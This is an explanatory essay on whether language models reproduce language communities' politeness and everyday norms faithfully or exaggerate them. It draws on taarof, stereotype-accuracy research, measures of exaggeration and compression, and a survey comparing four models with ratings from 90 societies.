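# Do language models learn a language community's norms or a caricature of them?

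## What separates a norm from a caricature of it?

People who share a language share not only grammar and vocabulary but also expectations about how to make a request, refuse one and disagree. Large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, now write in most of the world's major languages, and psychologists, linguists and computer scientists have begun to compare what the models write with what speakers do and think. A model may reproduce a community's expectations accurately, exaggerate them into a stereotype, understate the differences between communities, or apply one community's habits everywhere.

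A taxi ride in Iran shows the possibilities. At the end of the trip the driver waves the fare away and tells the passenger, "Be my guest this time." Gohari Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues (2025), in *We Politely Insist*, use this scene to introduce taarof, the Persian system of ritual politeness, in which what people say often differs from what they mean. The driver's offer is a courtesy, and the passenger's part is to insist on paying. Suppose a language model has to play the passenger:

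- A faithful reply insists: "No, I couldn't possibly. Please, let me pay for your service."
- An exaggerated reply insists too, but for five rounds, with oaths, blessings on the driver's children and a declaration that the passenger is unworthy of the cab.
- A weakened reply keeps a trace of the ritual. The passenger asks "Are you sure?" and, when the driver nods, puts the wallet away.
- A reply foreign to the community takes the offer at its word: "That's very kind, thank you so much!"

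The faithful and foreign wordings come from Gohari Sadr and colleagues; the other two are invented for contrast. The exaggerated reply is the hard one to catch because it gets the rule right, and an outsider might well pick it as the most Iranian of the four. A model can also exaggerate by using the ritual where it doesn't belong. In another of their scenes, an employee offers the chief executive a special traditional tea after a meeting, and refusing it could seem disrespectful. A model that has learned only "Iranians decline offers" will decline the tea.

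A single reply cannot show whether the model exaggerates, since some real passengers may insist five times. The answer depends on how many of them do, and finding that out requires a human baseline, meaning the measured answers or language of real members of the community.

### What people do, what they approve of, what they think others approve of

A norm is a community's shared expectation about how people do or should behave in a given situation. Here, the community is a group of people who share a language or dialect and expectations about its use. Such a community may not match a country, since Switzerland has several and Persian has speakers well beyond Iran. Much of the research still uses countries as a stand-in because survey data are grouped by country.

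The words "do or should" cover several different things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) distinguishes people's behaviour, their personal beliefs about how one ought to behave, and their beliefs about what others think one ought to do. These often differ. Everyone in a town may brush their teeth every morning, but the habit is not a norm if nobody does it because of what the neighbours do. A norm can also affect behaviour without being followed. Among the Ik, whom the anthropologist Colin Turnbull described during a famine, hunters went out alone so that nobody could expect them to share the catch. The norm of sharing shaped what they did, even though an observer would have seen no sharing. In a 1972 study, every landlord interviewed was willing to rent to an unmarried couple, but they estimated that only half of other landlords would.

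Psychologists call the landlords' mistake pluralistic ignorance, and it can involve most of a country. Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020), in *Misperceived Social Norms*, surveyed about 1,500 married Saudi men aged 18 to 35. Only 4% had a wife who was working outside the home at the time, but 82% agreed that women should be allowed to. When the researchers rewarded accurate guesses about the other respondents' answers, 92% guessed too low. The men do not seem to have been just saying what the researchers wanted to hear, because agreement was still 80% when the researchers hid each man's view by asking only how many statements in a list he supported. In a separate experiment with 500 men in Riyadh, the researchers told half of them how many men in their session really agreed. This raised the share who signed their wives up for a job-matching service from 23% to 32%, so false beliefs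 about each other had been holding some of the men back.

Asking whether a model knows Saudi norms therefore means asking three questions. A model that describes young Saudi husbands as opposed to women's employment is wrong about what they approve of. It is closer to what they believe about one another's views, and it fits the 4% quite well. Bursztyn and colleagues found that the misperception was small among men who often talked about the subject and very large among those who rarely did. A language model learns from what people put into words, so it may go wrong specifically on subjects where people keep their views to themselves.

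Members of a community also disagree, though usually within limits. In *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*, Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues (2025) note from earlier research that people within a society generally agree on how appropriate a behaviour is in a given situation, while ratings differ between societies. Eleven native Persian speakers gave the expected reply in 81.8% of Gohari Sadr and colleagues' scenes that call for taarof, so a model with a perfect score would practise taarof more consistently than they did. Norms also change over time. Compared with data from about twenty years earlier, the 2025 survey found norms that were more permissive overall but stricter for the most vulgar and inconsiderate behaviour, so a description of a norm can be accurate at first and later become outdated.

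### Stereotype, caricature and plain error

A stereotype is a generalisation about a group. In ordinary speech the word implies that the generalisation is false, but in psychology a stereotype may be accurate, exaggerated or false. A caricature is a narrower kind of generalisation that exaggerates traits that do distinguish the group.

*CoMPosT* (Cheng, Piccardi and Yang, 2023) brought the idea of caricature into language model research from the study of drawings. It starts from Perkins's 1975 definition of a caricature as "a symbol that exaggerates measurements relative to individuating norms". "Norms" here means the measurements that set a face apart, not social rules. By this definition, a caricature must both exaggerate and individuate, so the features it enlarges must be the ones that distinguish the subject from other people. Drawing a long nose even longer makes the sitter easier to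 recognise, but if a man with a short nose is drawn with a long one, the portrait no longer points to him. Cheng and colleagues likewise say that a complete distortion is not a caricature.

Groups differ on many topics, so individuation alone is not a fault, and a model that gave everybody the same opinions would hardly be an improvement. Cheng and colleagues see a problem when the group's features crowd out a meaningful response to the topic. In one of their examples, GPT-4, an OpenAI model, was asked to respond on computers and electronics. It wrote about the topic when responding as a "person", but about identity when responding as a nonbinary person, as though LGBTQ+ activism were all there was to such a person. Such output can mislead about the group even if it isn't hostile and is true of some individuals.

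A caricature can be corrected by scaling it down, but a wholly false portrayal can't. An Iranian passenger who presses the fare on the driver for ten minutes exaggerates a real habit, and a reader who knew how much Iranian passengers really insist could scale it down. An Iranian passenger who haggles over the fare after the driver has waived it doesn't reflect any real habit, so a reader has nothing to scale down and can't learn from him in which direction Iranians differ from other people.

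A made-up example helps distinguish the other terms. Suppose 80% of passengers in Tehran and 30% in London insist on paying when a driver offers a free ride, and a model has to estimate these rates or play passengers from both cities.

| | Tehran | London | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real passengers | 80% | 30% | 50 points |
| Exaggeration | 100% | 0% | 100 points |
| Compression | 60% | 50% | 10 points |
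| London's habits everywhere | 30% | 30% | none |
| False portrayal | 30% | 80% | 50 points, the wrong way |

Exaggeration makes the difference between groups larger than it is in people's own answers, and compression makes it smaller. Tehran is still above London in both rows, so both models would pass a test that checks only the order of the groups. The row with London's habits everywhere is the extreme case of compression, but readers need each group's result, not just the difference column, to tell whose habits the model used.

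A model flattens a group when it makes the members more alike than they are. This happens in the exaggerated row, where every passenger in Tehran behaves identically. In the compressed row, Tehran's passengers are more varied than the real ones, splitting 60 to 40 instead of 80 to 20. A model can also flatten a group without changing the difference between groups. If real Iranians rate some behaviour anywhere from 1 to 6, with an average of 4, and the model answers 4 every time, it gets the average right but loses the variation among people.

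### People can agree about a group and be wrong

People drew such portraits long before language models existed, and one large study measured their accuracy. In *National Character Does Not Reflect Mean Personality Trait Levels in 49 Cultures*, Terracciano, Abdel-Khalek and colleagues (2005) asked 3,989 people, mostly college students, to describe the typical member of their own culture on 30 scales, such as anxious to calm. They compared these descriptions with personality assessments of actual individuals: ratings of 11,479 people by someone who knew them, in 47 of the cultures, and self-reports from 25,732 people in 30.

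Any two raters agreed only modestly about their compatriots, with a median correlation of 0.17. Averaged over some 81 raters per culture, though, the portraits became very stable, with a median reliability of 0.94. The usual formula for pooling $k$ raters who correlate at $r$ gives the same figure:

$$\frac{kr}{1+(k-1)r} = \frac{81 \times 0.17}{1 + 80 \times 0.17} \approx 0.94$$

The formula has no term for the truth, so averaging cancels the raters' individual differences but keeps whatever they share, including their mistakes.

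The mistakes were large. Across cultures, the median correlation between perceived and assessed traits was 0.04, which is almost zero. Students described the typical German-speaking Swiss as 28 points more conscientious than the typical Indonesian, on a scale where 10 points is one standard deviation, while the largest difference in rated conscientiousness between any two cultures was 8. Terracciano and colleagues remark that national stereotypes, if accurate at all, exaggerate, but a correlation this low gives little reason to think they are accurate. By Perkins's criteria, most of these portraits fail as caricatures because the features they enlarge do not reliably tell the groups apart. Canadians and Americans had similar personality profiles when people rated individuals they knew, and nearly opposite ones when they described the typical compatriot. Some other stereotypes are more accurate.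 The belief that women are warmer and men more assertive matches the direction of measured differences, though those differences are small.

One objection is that personality ratings may not be comparable across countries. If Indonesians judge each other's diligence against other Indonesians, every country will look average and the data will hide real differences. Terracciano and colleagues reply that average scores do vary between cultures, and that self-reports and ratings by others agree on how they vary. Snefjella, Schmidtke and Kuperman (2018), in *National character stereotypes mirror language use*, consider the dispute unsettled but side with the ratings, and cite a later replication in 26 cultures that found national stereotypes to be only weakly accurate.

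Terracciano and colleagues point to media, hearsay, education, history and jokes as the channels that pass on stereotypes of national character, and much of that is text. Snefjella and colleagues found that the way people write may be another source. From 40 million tweets, they extracted the words and emojis most typical of Canadians and of Americans, showed them to people who did not know where they came from, and asked what sort of person would use them. The answers closely resembled the national stereotypes, including that of the agreeable Canadian, although personality tests find no reliable difference between the two nations. The study does not establish whether the writing causes the stereotypes or whether both have some other cause.

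A language model trained on such tweets could learn a false idea of Canadians' personalities without reading a single sentence about Canadians. But the tweets are also examples of how Canadians write to each other, so a model that writes agreeably when it writes as a Canadian may have learned something true about their manners.

### Face, and two ways of being polite

Most of the vocabulary for describing politeness in speech comes from the linguists Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson's *Politeness: Some Universals in Language Usage* (1987). Its central concept is face, the public self-image that everyone wants to maintain. Face has two sides: the desire to be liked and approved of, and the desire to be left free to act. Requests, refusals and criticism threaten one side or the other, and speakers soften them in two corresponding ways.

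Positive politeness shows liking or shared ground, as in "You're brilliant with computers, mate, come and look at mine." Negative politeness softens the imposition by hedging or indirectness, as in "Sorry to bother you, but could you possibly look at my computer if you have a minute?" "Negative" refers to the wish to be left alone, not to rudeness. In Brown and Levinson's account, how much softening a request needs depends on the distance between the speakers, the power one has over the other, and how large an imposition their culture considers the request to be. Communities can therefore differ in how much softening they expect for the same request, and a model can get the difference wrong. It might, for example, have every English speaker apologise three times before making a small request. Taarof is a harder test for general ideas of politeness, because the passenger who thanks the driver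 and leaves has been perfectly polite but has still broken the rule.

### How a model comes by its norms, and three ways to test it

A language model first learns by predicting what comes next in raw text. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual continuation more probable. The model learns habits of speech along with grammar and facts, because they too help it predict the next word. The task itself doesn't distinguish an Iranian's own messages from a travel guide's page on Iranians or a comedian's routine about them. Post-training then turns the raw model into an assistant. Developers show it examples of good answers, have people or other models judge its replies, and train it further to favour the replies those judges prefer. This stage brings in the developers' and judges' own ideas of a helpful, courteous reply.

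Wang (2026), in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, points out that naming a country in a prompt may move a model's answers toward the attitudes people there hold or toward what others say about the country, and that agreement with national averages cannot show which has happened. The evidence from Terracciano's students is the reason to take the second possibility seriously.

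Researchers test models in three ways, and the results are not interchangeable. One is to ask the model about a community. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) had models estimate the average rating that people in a named society would give a behaviour in a particular situation. Another is to use a persona prompt, which instructs the model to answer as a member of a named group. Wang tried both on the same profiles, having the model speak as the respondent ("I am female") and, separately, predict how a person with that background would respond. The results could differ if, for example, a model correctly stated that Iranian passengers insist on paying when offered a free ride, but accepted the ride when playing a passenger. The two methods also expose different faults. A few hundred persona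 answers can show whether a model flattens the differences between individuals, but an estimated average cannot.

The remaining way is to name no community and record the norms the model shows by default. This default profile matters because most people who use an assistant never tell it where they are from. Eriksson and colleagues had four models rate 150 everyday scenes without naming a society, then compared the results with the same models' ratings for 90 named societies. The United States was the closest match for three of the models and the second closest for the fourth. When the researchers instead compared the default profile with survey answers from people in the 90 societies, the United States ranked only between 4th and 24th, depending on the model, so the profile is less distinctively American than it appears from the models' own ratings.

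## How can exaggeration be measured?

Researchers can measure some norms by counting, for example, how many passengers insist on paying for a taxi. But most norms are matters of degree, so surveys ask people for ratings and researchers compare the averages. Suppose members of two invented communities, A and B, rate how direct one should be when turning down a colleague's request, from 1 (very roundabout) to 6 (very blunt), and A averages 4.0 while B averages 3.0. A model can get the size of the difference, its direction, or the variety within each community wrong while getting the other two right, so a single score for "cultural accuracy" doesn't show which error it made.

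### Size and order

With two communities, the distance between them is a subtraction. For ninety societies, Eriksson and colleagues use the standard deviation (SD), which measures how far a set of numbers typically lies from its average. For each everyday scene, they divide the SD of the model's estimates across societies by the SD of the survey averages across the same societies:

$$\text{size ratio} = \frac{\text{SD of the model's estimates across groups}}{\text{SD of people's averages across groups}}$$

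A ratio of 1 means that the model puts the groups exactly as far apart as they are in the survey. A higher ratio is exaggeration and a lower one is compression. (Eriksson and colleagues call the ratio "compression", even though a higher number means less of it.) OpenAI's GPT-5 had an average ratio of 0.49. If a model with that ratio got the midpoint between A and B right, it would put them at about 3.75 and 3.25.

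The size ratio does not depend on which group has the higher average, so a model that swapped A and B would still have a perfect ratio of 1. Pattern accuracy detects this error. It is the correlation, across groups, between the model's averages and people's averages. It equals 1 when the two rise and fall exactly in step, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when the model's pattern is exactly reversed. Stretching or shrinking all the differences by the same factor leaves it unchanged. The measure needs a fair number of groups, because with only A and B the correlation can only be 1 or −1.

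The choice of what to correlate also matters. When ratings are correlated across scenes, a model that has learned that laughing is appropriate at a party but not at a funeral will correlate well with the ratings from almost any society. This is little evidence that it knows how societies differ. Eriksson and colleagues therefore take one scene at a time and correlate the ratings across societies.

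Low pattern accuracy should change how we read a low size ratio. Suppose a forecaster's estimates correlate with the truth at only 0.3. To keep the squared errors small, the forecaster should hedge, and the best spread for the estimates is then 0.3 times the real spread. So some compression is just what a sensible guesser with little information would produce. GPT-5's average pattern accuracy was 0.27, which makes a size ratio of 0.49 look rather bold. As a portrait of the world, its estimates make societies too similar. As guesses, they separate societies more than the model's knowledge of them justifies. (This is a rough comparison, since both figures are averages over 150 scenes.)

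Luck in the sampling affects both measures. Half of the survey averages rest on 54 ratings or fewer, so part of the difference between two societies comes from who happened to answer. This noise pushes the survey averages apart, which lowers the size ratio, and it also weakens the correlation. Eriksson and colleagues corrected for it by splitting each society's respondents into two halves. A real difference between societies should appear in both halves, while an accident of sampling should appear in only one, so what the halves have in common gives an estimate of the real variation. For the correlation, they used the standard adjustment

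$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r_{\text{observed}}}{\sqrt{\text{reliability of survey} \times \text{reliability of model}}}$$

where reliability is the agreement between two halves of the same data, adjusted to the full amount of data. An observed correlation of 0.30 with reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.9 would become 0.35. The corrections moved their results only slightly, with size ratios of 0.47 to 0.54 across four models, so noise in the survey does not explain the compression.

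### The kernel of truth

The size ratio describes an exaggeration without suggesting how it might arise. Economists have a formula that does both. Bordalo, Coffman and colleagues (2016), in *Stereotypes*, start from an idea of the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky: people judge a group by its representative types, the ones that are more common in that group than in some comparison group. They measure how representative a type $t$ is of group $A$, compared with group $B$, by a ratio of frequencies:

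$$R = \frac{\Pr(t \mid A)}{\Pr(t \mid B)}$$

One example of exaggeration is the belief that Floridians are elderly. Only about 17% of Florida's residents are over 65, and far more are between 19 and 44. But Florida differs most from the rest of the United States in its share of residents over 65, so that group comes to mind first and people give it too much weight.

In the earlier invented taxi example, 80% of passengers insist on paying in Tehran and 30% in London. Insisting therefore has a representativeness of 80/30, or 2.7, for Tehran, and accepting the free ride has 20/70, or 0.29. In one version of the model, a person estimates how common each response is by multiplying its true frequency by its representativeness, raised to some power, and then rescaling the results to add up to 100%. With a power of 1, the person estimates that 97% of passengers insist in Tehran and 4% in London.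 The person is right that insisting is more common in Tehran, but puts the gap at 93 points instead of 50.

The theory predicts that people's image of a group will change when the comparison group changes, even if the group itself stays the same. To test this, Bordalo and colleagues showed 301 people a picture of 25 cartoon girls, 13 in purple shirts and 12 in green, next to 25 boys. When the boys wore the same mix of colours, 35% of participants wrongly picked green as the girls' most common colour. When the boys wore blue instead of green, so that only girls wore green, 46% did. Across the wider series of experiments, the results went in the predicted direction in 8 of 11 samples. Exaggeration by a language model is also relative to a comparison group. A model might overstate what separates Iranians from Americans and understate what separates them from Turks.

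For averages, the theory reduces to a short formula, which Bordalo and colleagues derive as an approximation for groups that are fairly similar:

$$\text{predicted mean of } A = (1+\gamma) \times \text{real mean of } A \;-\; \gamma \times \text{real mean of } B$$

The Greek letter γ (gamma) stands for the strength of the exaggeration. With γ = 0.5, the prediction for A on the directness scale is 1.5 × 4.0 − 0.5 × 3.0 = 4.5. For B it is 1.5 × 3.0 − 0.5 × 4.0 = 2.5. The real gap of 1 point has become 2 points. In general, subtracting one prediction from the other gives

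$$\text{predicted gap} = (1+2\gamma) \times \text{real gap}$$

so for two groups the size ratio and γ carry the same information. A size ratio of 0.49 corresponds to a γ of about −0.26. At −0.5 the gap disappears, and below that the groups change places. Negative values are outside the theory, which assumes that people overweight what distinguishes a group. They can still describe a model's output, but the story about what comes to mind no longer explains it.

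This pattern is called "kernel of truth" because the stereotype has the right direction but the wrong size. Bordalo and colleagues compared Americans' beliefs about liberals and conservatives with the groups' actual positions and found that people overestimated the gap in 109 of 111 comparisons. They also note that studies of beliefs about race and gender are more mixed, with many finding roughly accurate beliefs and some finding underestimation. We should therefore check whether γ is positive in each domain.

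The formula can mislead when it is applied to only one group's average. *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models Through Representative Heuristics* (Jeoung, Ge and colleagues, 2025) uses it to compare models' and people's descriptions of the two American parties, and its topic-by-topic results calculate γ from the Republican average alone. On a 7-point scale about women's roles, Republicans averaged 2.83 and Democrats 2.56, while people asked to place the two parties put them at 3.74 and 2.95. People therefore roughly tripled the gap, from 0.27 to 0.79, but the paper's γ of 3.26 would mean that they had multiplied it by more than seven. They had placed both parties too high, and a calculation based on one party treats that shared shift as exaggeration. Dividing by the small real gap inflates the result further.

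The opposite happened on the general scale from liberal to conservative. People placed the Republicans almost exactly right, which gives a γ of 0.05, but they placed the Democrats half a point too far to the left, so the perceived gap was more than a third larger than the real one. Calculating γ from both parties' averages would give about 0.96 for women's roles and 0.18 for the general scale. It seems safer to work from the gap and to report the real gap in scale points next to γ, so that readers can see when a large γ reflects a small difference.

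### Spread within a community

Now suppose a model gets both averages right but understates the variation within each community. Real members have an SD of 1.0 around their community's average, while simulated members have an SD of 0.3. The size ratio is 1, γ is 0 and the order is correct. Yet the model still exaggerates how distinct the communities are, because the simulated communities overlap much less than the real ones. If ratings follow a normal curve, 69% of real people in A are above the scale's midpoint of 3.5, compared with 95% of simulated ones. In B, the share is 31% for real people and 5% for simulated ones.

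The table adds the share of all the variation among individuals that community membership accounts for, assuming equal numbers from A and B.

| | Average of A | Average of B | SD within each | Above 3.5 in A | Above 3.5 in B | Variation due to community |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 4.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 69% | 31% | 20% |
| Exaggerated averages (γ = 0.5) | 4.5 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 84% | 16% | 50% |
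| Compressed averages (size ratio 0.49) | 3.75 | 3.25 | 1.0 | 60% | 40% | 6% |
| Correct averages, flattened members | 4.0 | 3.0 | 0.3 | 95% | 5% | 74% |
| Compressed averages, flattened members | 3.75 | 3.25 | 0.3 | 79% | 21% | 40% |

The two measures give opposite results for the model in the bottom row. It makes the communities too similar by the size ratio, but makes community twice as important as it really is by the last column. Both measures are correct, because the gap between the community averages has halved while the differences among people in the same community have shrunk even more. As a result, you can infer more about a simulated person from their community than you can about a real person.

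This may help to explain why published findings seem to contradict each other. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) measures how much of the variation in answers group membership explains, and finds that models overstate it for most combinations of question and group. In the American General Social Survey, people's political views explain about 10% of the variation in attitudes to gender roles, but in the models they explain 60–69%. The paper reports the same tendency for countries, and concludes that models stereotype groups and do not "flatten" them, meaning erase the differences between them (called compression here). This seems to be the reverse of what Eriksson and colleagues found. The two studies differ in their questions and in how they prompted the models, but the bottom row of the table shows that the choice of measure alone could produce such a disagreement.

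There is good evidence that models' answers vary too little. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) compares predicted and human answers in a dataset called SocSci210. For the median outcome, the standard deviation of the model's answers was 0.49 times that of people's answers, and on 28 outcomes the model gave the same answer every time. (This 0.49 matches GPT-5's size ratio only by coincidence, as it concerns differences between individuals, not between societies.) *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) cites six other comparisons that found lower variance in models than in people. It also cites large replications in which effects in models correlated moderately or strongly with those in people but were bigger on average. Psychologists often express effects in standard deviations, and too narrow a spread is enough to inflate an effect measured that way.

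A model can match a community's SD and still misrepresent how its members' views are distributed. Half of a community may favour blunt refusals and the other half roundabout ones, with hardly anyone in between. A model that puts most members near the middle and a few at the extremes could match both the average and the SD. *Item-Mean Surrogates* therefore also checks whether distributions with two peaks lose one of them. This check is important for norms because a community with two camps may have no shared norm on the matter.

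To test whether a model represents the differences between people, researchers have to ask it to play people with different ages, jobs and opinions, and compare its answers with those of real respondents who have the same backgrounds. Repeating the same prompt doesn't measure these differences, because models choose their words partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. When Jeoung and colleagues raised it from 0 to 2 for GPT-4, the variation between repeated answers rose from nothing to about 11% of the average answer, while the average error barely changed. A researcher could therefore make a simulated community look more diverse just by raising the temperature.

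### Caricature in free text

Ratings can miss exaggeration that a reader would notice at once in a text. Nicolas and Caliskan (2024), in *Directionality and representativeness are differentiable components of stereotypes in large language models*, report that Americans rate nurses and doctors as about equally warm and equally competent on numerical scales. But when asked to list characteristics in their own words, they write mostly about warmth for nurses and about competence for doctors. Nicolas and Caliskan use "representativeness" to mean how much of a stereotype concerns a given trait, whereas Bordalo and colleagues use the same word for their ratio. In lists that ChatGPT produced, how warm a group seemed explained only about 5% of the variation in how much of the list was about warmth. A model could therefore give a community the right score for politeness and still write only about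 its politeness.

Cheng and colleagues designed CoMPosT to detect this kind of one-track text. They used GPT-4 to generate 100 texts for each combination of persona and topic. One combination pairs the persona "nonbinary person" with the topic "how to read guitar music", and the prompt asks for a comment posted to an online forum. The method then goes as follows.

1. **Make two sets of default texts.** In one set, the prompt keeps the topic but mentions only "a person". These comments show what the model writes when the topic leads. In the other, the prompt keeps the persona but gives no topic, which shows what the model associates with nonbinary people in general.
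2. **Test for individuation.** Software turns each comment into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that comments with similar meanings get similar numbers. A classifier, a program that learns to sort items into categories, trains on 80% of the comments by the nonbinary person and by "a person" about guitar music. It then has to tell the remaining 20% apart. If it does no better than guessing, the procedure stops, since a caricature has to individuate.
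3. **Build an axis from topic to persona.** Cheng and colleagues pick out the words that are significantly more common in one set of defaults than in the other. For a Hispanic person and the topic of relationships, the persona end included "heritage", "proud" and "celebrate", and the topic end included "partner" and "advice". They average the embeddings for the words at each end and subtract one average from the other.
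4. **Find where the comments fall on that axis.** The average similarity between the comments and the axis gives a raw number $c$, which they rescale:

$$\text{exaggeration} = \frac{c - c_{\text{topic}}}{c_{\text{persona}} - c_{\text{topic}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{topic}}$ is the value for comments by "a person" on the topic, and $c_{\text{persona}}$ is the value for comments by the persona on no topic. If these were −0.10 and 0.30, and the comments being tested scored 0.18, the exaggeration would be 0.28/0.40 = 0.7, which is most of the way from a discussion of guitar notation to a general statement about being nonbinary. GPT-4's actual comments leaned the same way. One by the nonbinary persona described learning to read music as an "empowering journey" beyond the limits of gender, while the comments by "a man" praised a clear step-by-step guide.

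The method compares the model's output only with other output from the same model, not with comments by real people. Real nonbinary guitarists may never mention gender when they discuss notation, in which case 0.7 is a gross exaggeration. But on a topic like relationships, some real Hispanic writers may well bring up family and heritage, and their texts might score 0.4 or 0.6. Without scores for real texts, nobody can tell how much of a high score is caricature and how much is a real difference. Collecting comments by members of the group and placing them on the same axis would show how far the model overshoots.

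Cheng and colleagues point out that models' defaults also lean towards Western, white and male perspectives, so a group close to the default may get a low score for that reason. They found low caricature scores for "a woman" even though GPT-4, when simulating women, wrote happily about new vacuum cleaners. The individuation test can also be too easy. In an interview format, the classifier distinguished every persona from the default with an average accuracy above 95%, so the results could not be used to compare personas. The axis measures what a text is about, so it may also miss exaggerated norms of conduct. An Iranian passenger who refuses a free ride five times may talk only about the fare, and whether the method detects the exaggeration depends on whether the formulas of refusal are among the words at the persona end of the axis.

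### How good is the human baseline?

The other measures compare models with people, so an error in the human data looks like an error in the model. Most cross-cultural surveys use convenience samples, made up of whoever the researchers could reach. In the survey used in Eriksson and colleagues' study, on average 70% of respondents were students, and the average age was 28. If students in one country come mainly from rich urban families and students in another come from all parts of society, some of the difference between the two countries' averages reflects class rather than national norms.

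Eriksson and colleagues made several checks on their samples. Most participants were students, so it is only weakly reassuring that the averages for students alone were almost identical to those for everyone (a correlation of 0.98). Asking GPT-5 specifically about university students was more informative. This raised its pattern accuracy only from 0.28 to 0.30, so the model had not simply been describing the wrong people. The researchers also compared three values measured in the same survey with nationally representative surveys, and found correlations from 0.73, for views on freedom of choice, to 0.85, for belief in God. The samples therefore capture a good part of how countries differ, at least on those values. The study had no representative survey of everyday norms, so it could not check those in the same way.

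People from different countries also use rating scales differently. *Response Style and Cross-Cultural Comparisons of Rating Scales* (1995) analysed how more than 5,000 high school students in Japan, Taiwan, Canada and the United States answered 57 seven-point questions. The Japanese and Taiwanese students chose the midpoint more often than the North Americans, and the Americans chose the extremes more often than anyone else. Suppose an American and a Japanese student disapprove equally of a blunt refusal, but the American circles 1 and the Japanese student circles 3. The survey would then show a difference in norms that doesn't exist. A model that gave both countries the same rating would be right about the norm but would appear to compress the difference between them.

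Ratings can also hide real differences if people judge by local standards, as in the objection to Terracciano and colleagues' personality data. Heine, Lehman and colleagues (2002), in *What's Wrong with Cross-Cultural Comparisons of Subjective Likert Scales?*, call this the reference-group effect. (A Likert scale runs from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree".) In their example, a man of 5 feet 9 inches gives his height a higher rating than a man of 5 feet 11 inches gives his, because the first lives where men average 5 feet 8 inches and the second where they average 6 feet.

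Their evidence concerns collectivism, the tendency to put the group's goals before one's own. Experts on the cultures agreed that East Asians are more collectivistic than North Americans, but standard rating scales did not show it. When the researchers changed whom people compared themselves with, the expected difference grew. The difference was also larger between people of different cultural backgrounds living in one country, who presumably judge themselves by more similar standards, than between people in different countries. This fits the theory, but the experts could agree and still be wrong, as could Terracciano and colleagues' students.

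Kusano and Jami (2025) challenge the reference group effect in *What's Wrong With the Reference Group Effect in Cross-Cultural Research?* They reason that if people compared themselves only with their compatriots, self-rated social status should be unrelated to national wealth. In two large international surveys, they instead found a strong tendency for people in richer countries to rate themselves higher. They take this as a reason to trust differences on rating scales at face value. That seems too broad a conclusion from one topic. People everywhere see foreign wealth on screens and in shops, so they may have a worldwide standard for it. It is much less obvious that they have one for how bluntly colleagues refuse a favour.

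How much either problem matters depends on the question. People tend to compare themselves with their neighbours when they rate "I am a direct person", but mostly not when they answer "How appropriate is it to laugh at a funeral?" Heine and colleagues cite earlier work in which concrete scenarios revealed differences between Chinese and American values that ordinary rating scales had missed. Surveys about specific scenes are therefore more trustworthy than personality questionnaires, though respondents may still differ in how readily they choose extreme ratings. One way to check is to have respondents in every country rate the same fictional characters, described in short passages called anchoring vignettes. If a character who refuses a request in fixed words gets a 5 for bluntness in one country and a 3 in another, respondents in the two countries are using the scale differently. *The effect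 of response style on self-reported conscientiousness across 20 countries* (2012) used anchoring vignettes to test whether people judge their own conscientiousness by different standards.

Ratings are of limited use for studying speech, so researchers need examples of what people say. A common shortcut is the discourse completion task, a written scene with a blank for the reply, such as "Your colleague asks you to work on Saturday. You say: ____." People and models can complete the same scene, which makes their replies easy to compare. But people at a desk have time to think, nothing at stake and nobody answering back. They may write what they consider the proper reply, and such replies are better evidence of their norms than of their behavior. A single blank also can't capture a ritual like taarof, which takes several turns. A model that insists three times in a conversation could therefore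 look like a caricature compared with the written replies, even though passengers do the same.

Recorded talk has the hesitations, repeated offers and interruptions that a written task leaves out, but no two recordings contain quite the same situation. If colleagues in one set of recordings refuse more gently than those in another, they may have been refusing larger favours or talking to their bosses. It is also hard to record enough examples of a rare situation, and people who know they are being recorded may be more polite than usual. Written answers are a fair baseline for a model that completes the same written task, but a claim about how a model converses needs a baseline of people conversing.

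## Do models know how everyday norms differ between societies?

In the Global Study of Everyday Norms, conducted between July 2023 and May 2024, 25,422 people in 90 societies rated how appropriate everyday behaviours are in different situations. The survey combined 15 behaviours, such as arguing, kissing, crying and reading a newspaper, with 10 situations, such as a funeral, a job interview and a bus, to make 150 scenes. Each participant rated a random selection of scenes in a local language, on a six-point scale from −2.5 (extremely inappropriate) to +2.5 (extremely appropriate).

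Eriksson and colleagues used these ratings to test OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.4, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. They asked each model to imagine a number of people from a named society rating a scene, such as arguing at a party, and to estimate the average rating to two decimals. They repeated the question five times for each society and scene and averaged the replies.

| | GPT-5 | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
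|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size ratio | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Size ratio, survey noise removed | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| Pattern accuracy | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Pattern accuracy, noise removed | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.40 |
| Correlation with people across scenes, one society at a time | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Spread across scenes, relative to people's | 1.58 | 1.42 | 1.33 | 1.51 |

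All four models predict differences between societies that are about half as large as the measured ones. They are also poor at predicting which societies are stricter about a given scene. Pattern accuracy fell below 0.30 for 49% to 66% of the scenes, depending on the model.

The researchers first explored GPT-5's results without a fixed hypothesis. In April 2026, before querying the other three models, they publicly registered two predictions. They predicted that the size ratio and its whole 95% interval would be below 1, and that models would rank societies better on behaviour that people consider vulgar. Both predictions held for all three models. The new test was valuable because GPT-5's original figures were wrong. A software fault had left out about 84% of its stored ratings, and fixing it moved the size ratio from 0.58 to 0.49 and the pattern accuracy from 0.21 to 0.27. The one departure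 from the plan was that Gemini used intermediate reasoning before answering, although the registration said that no model would.

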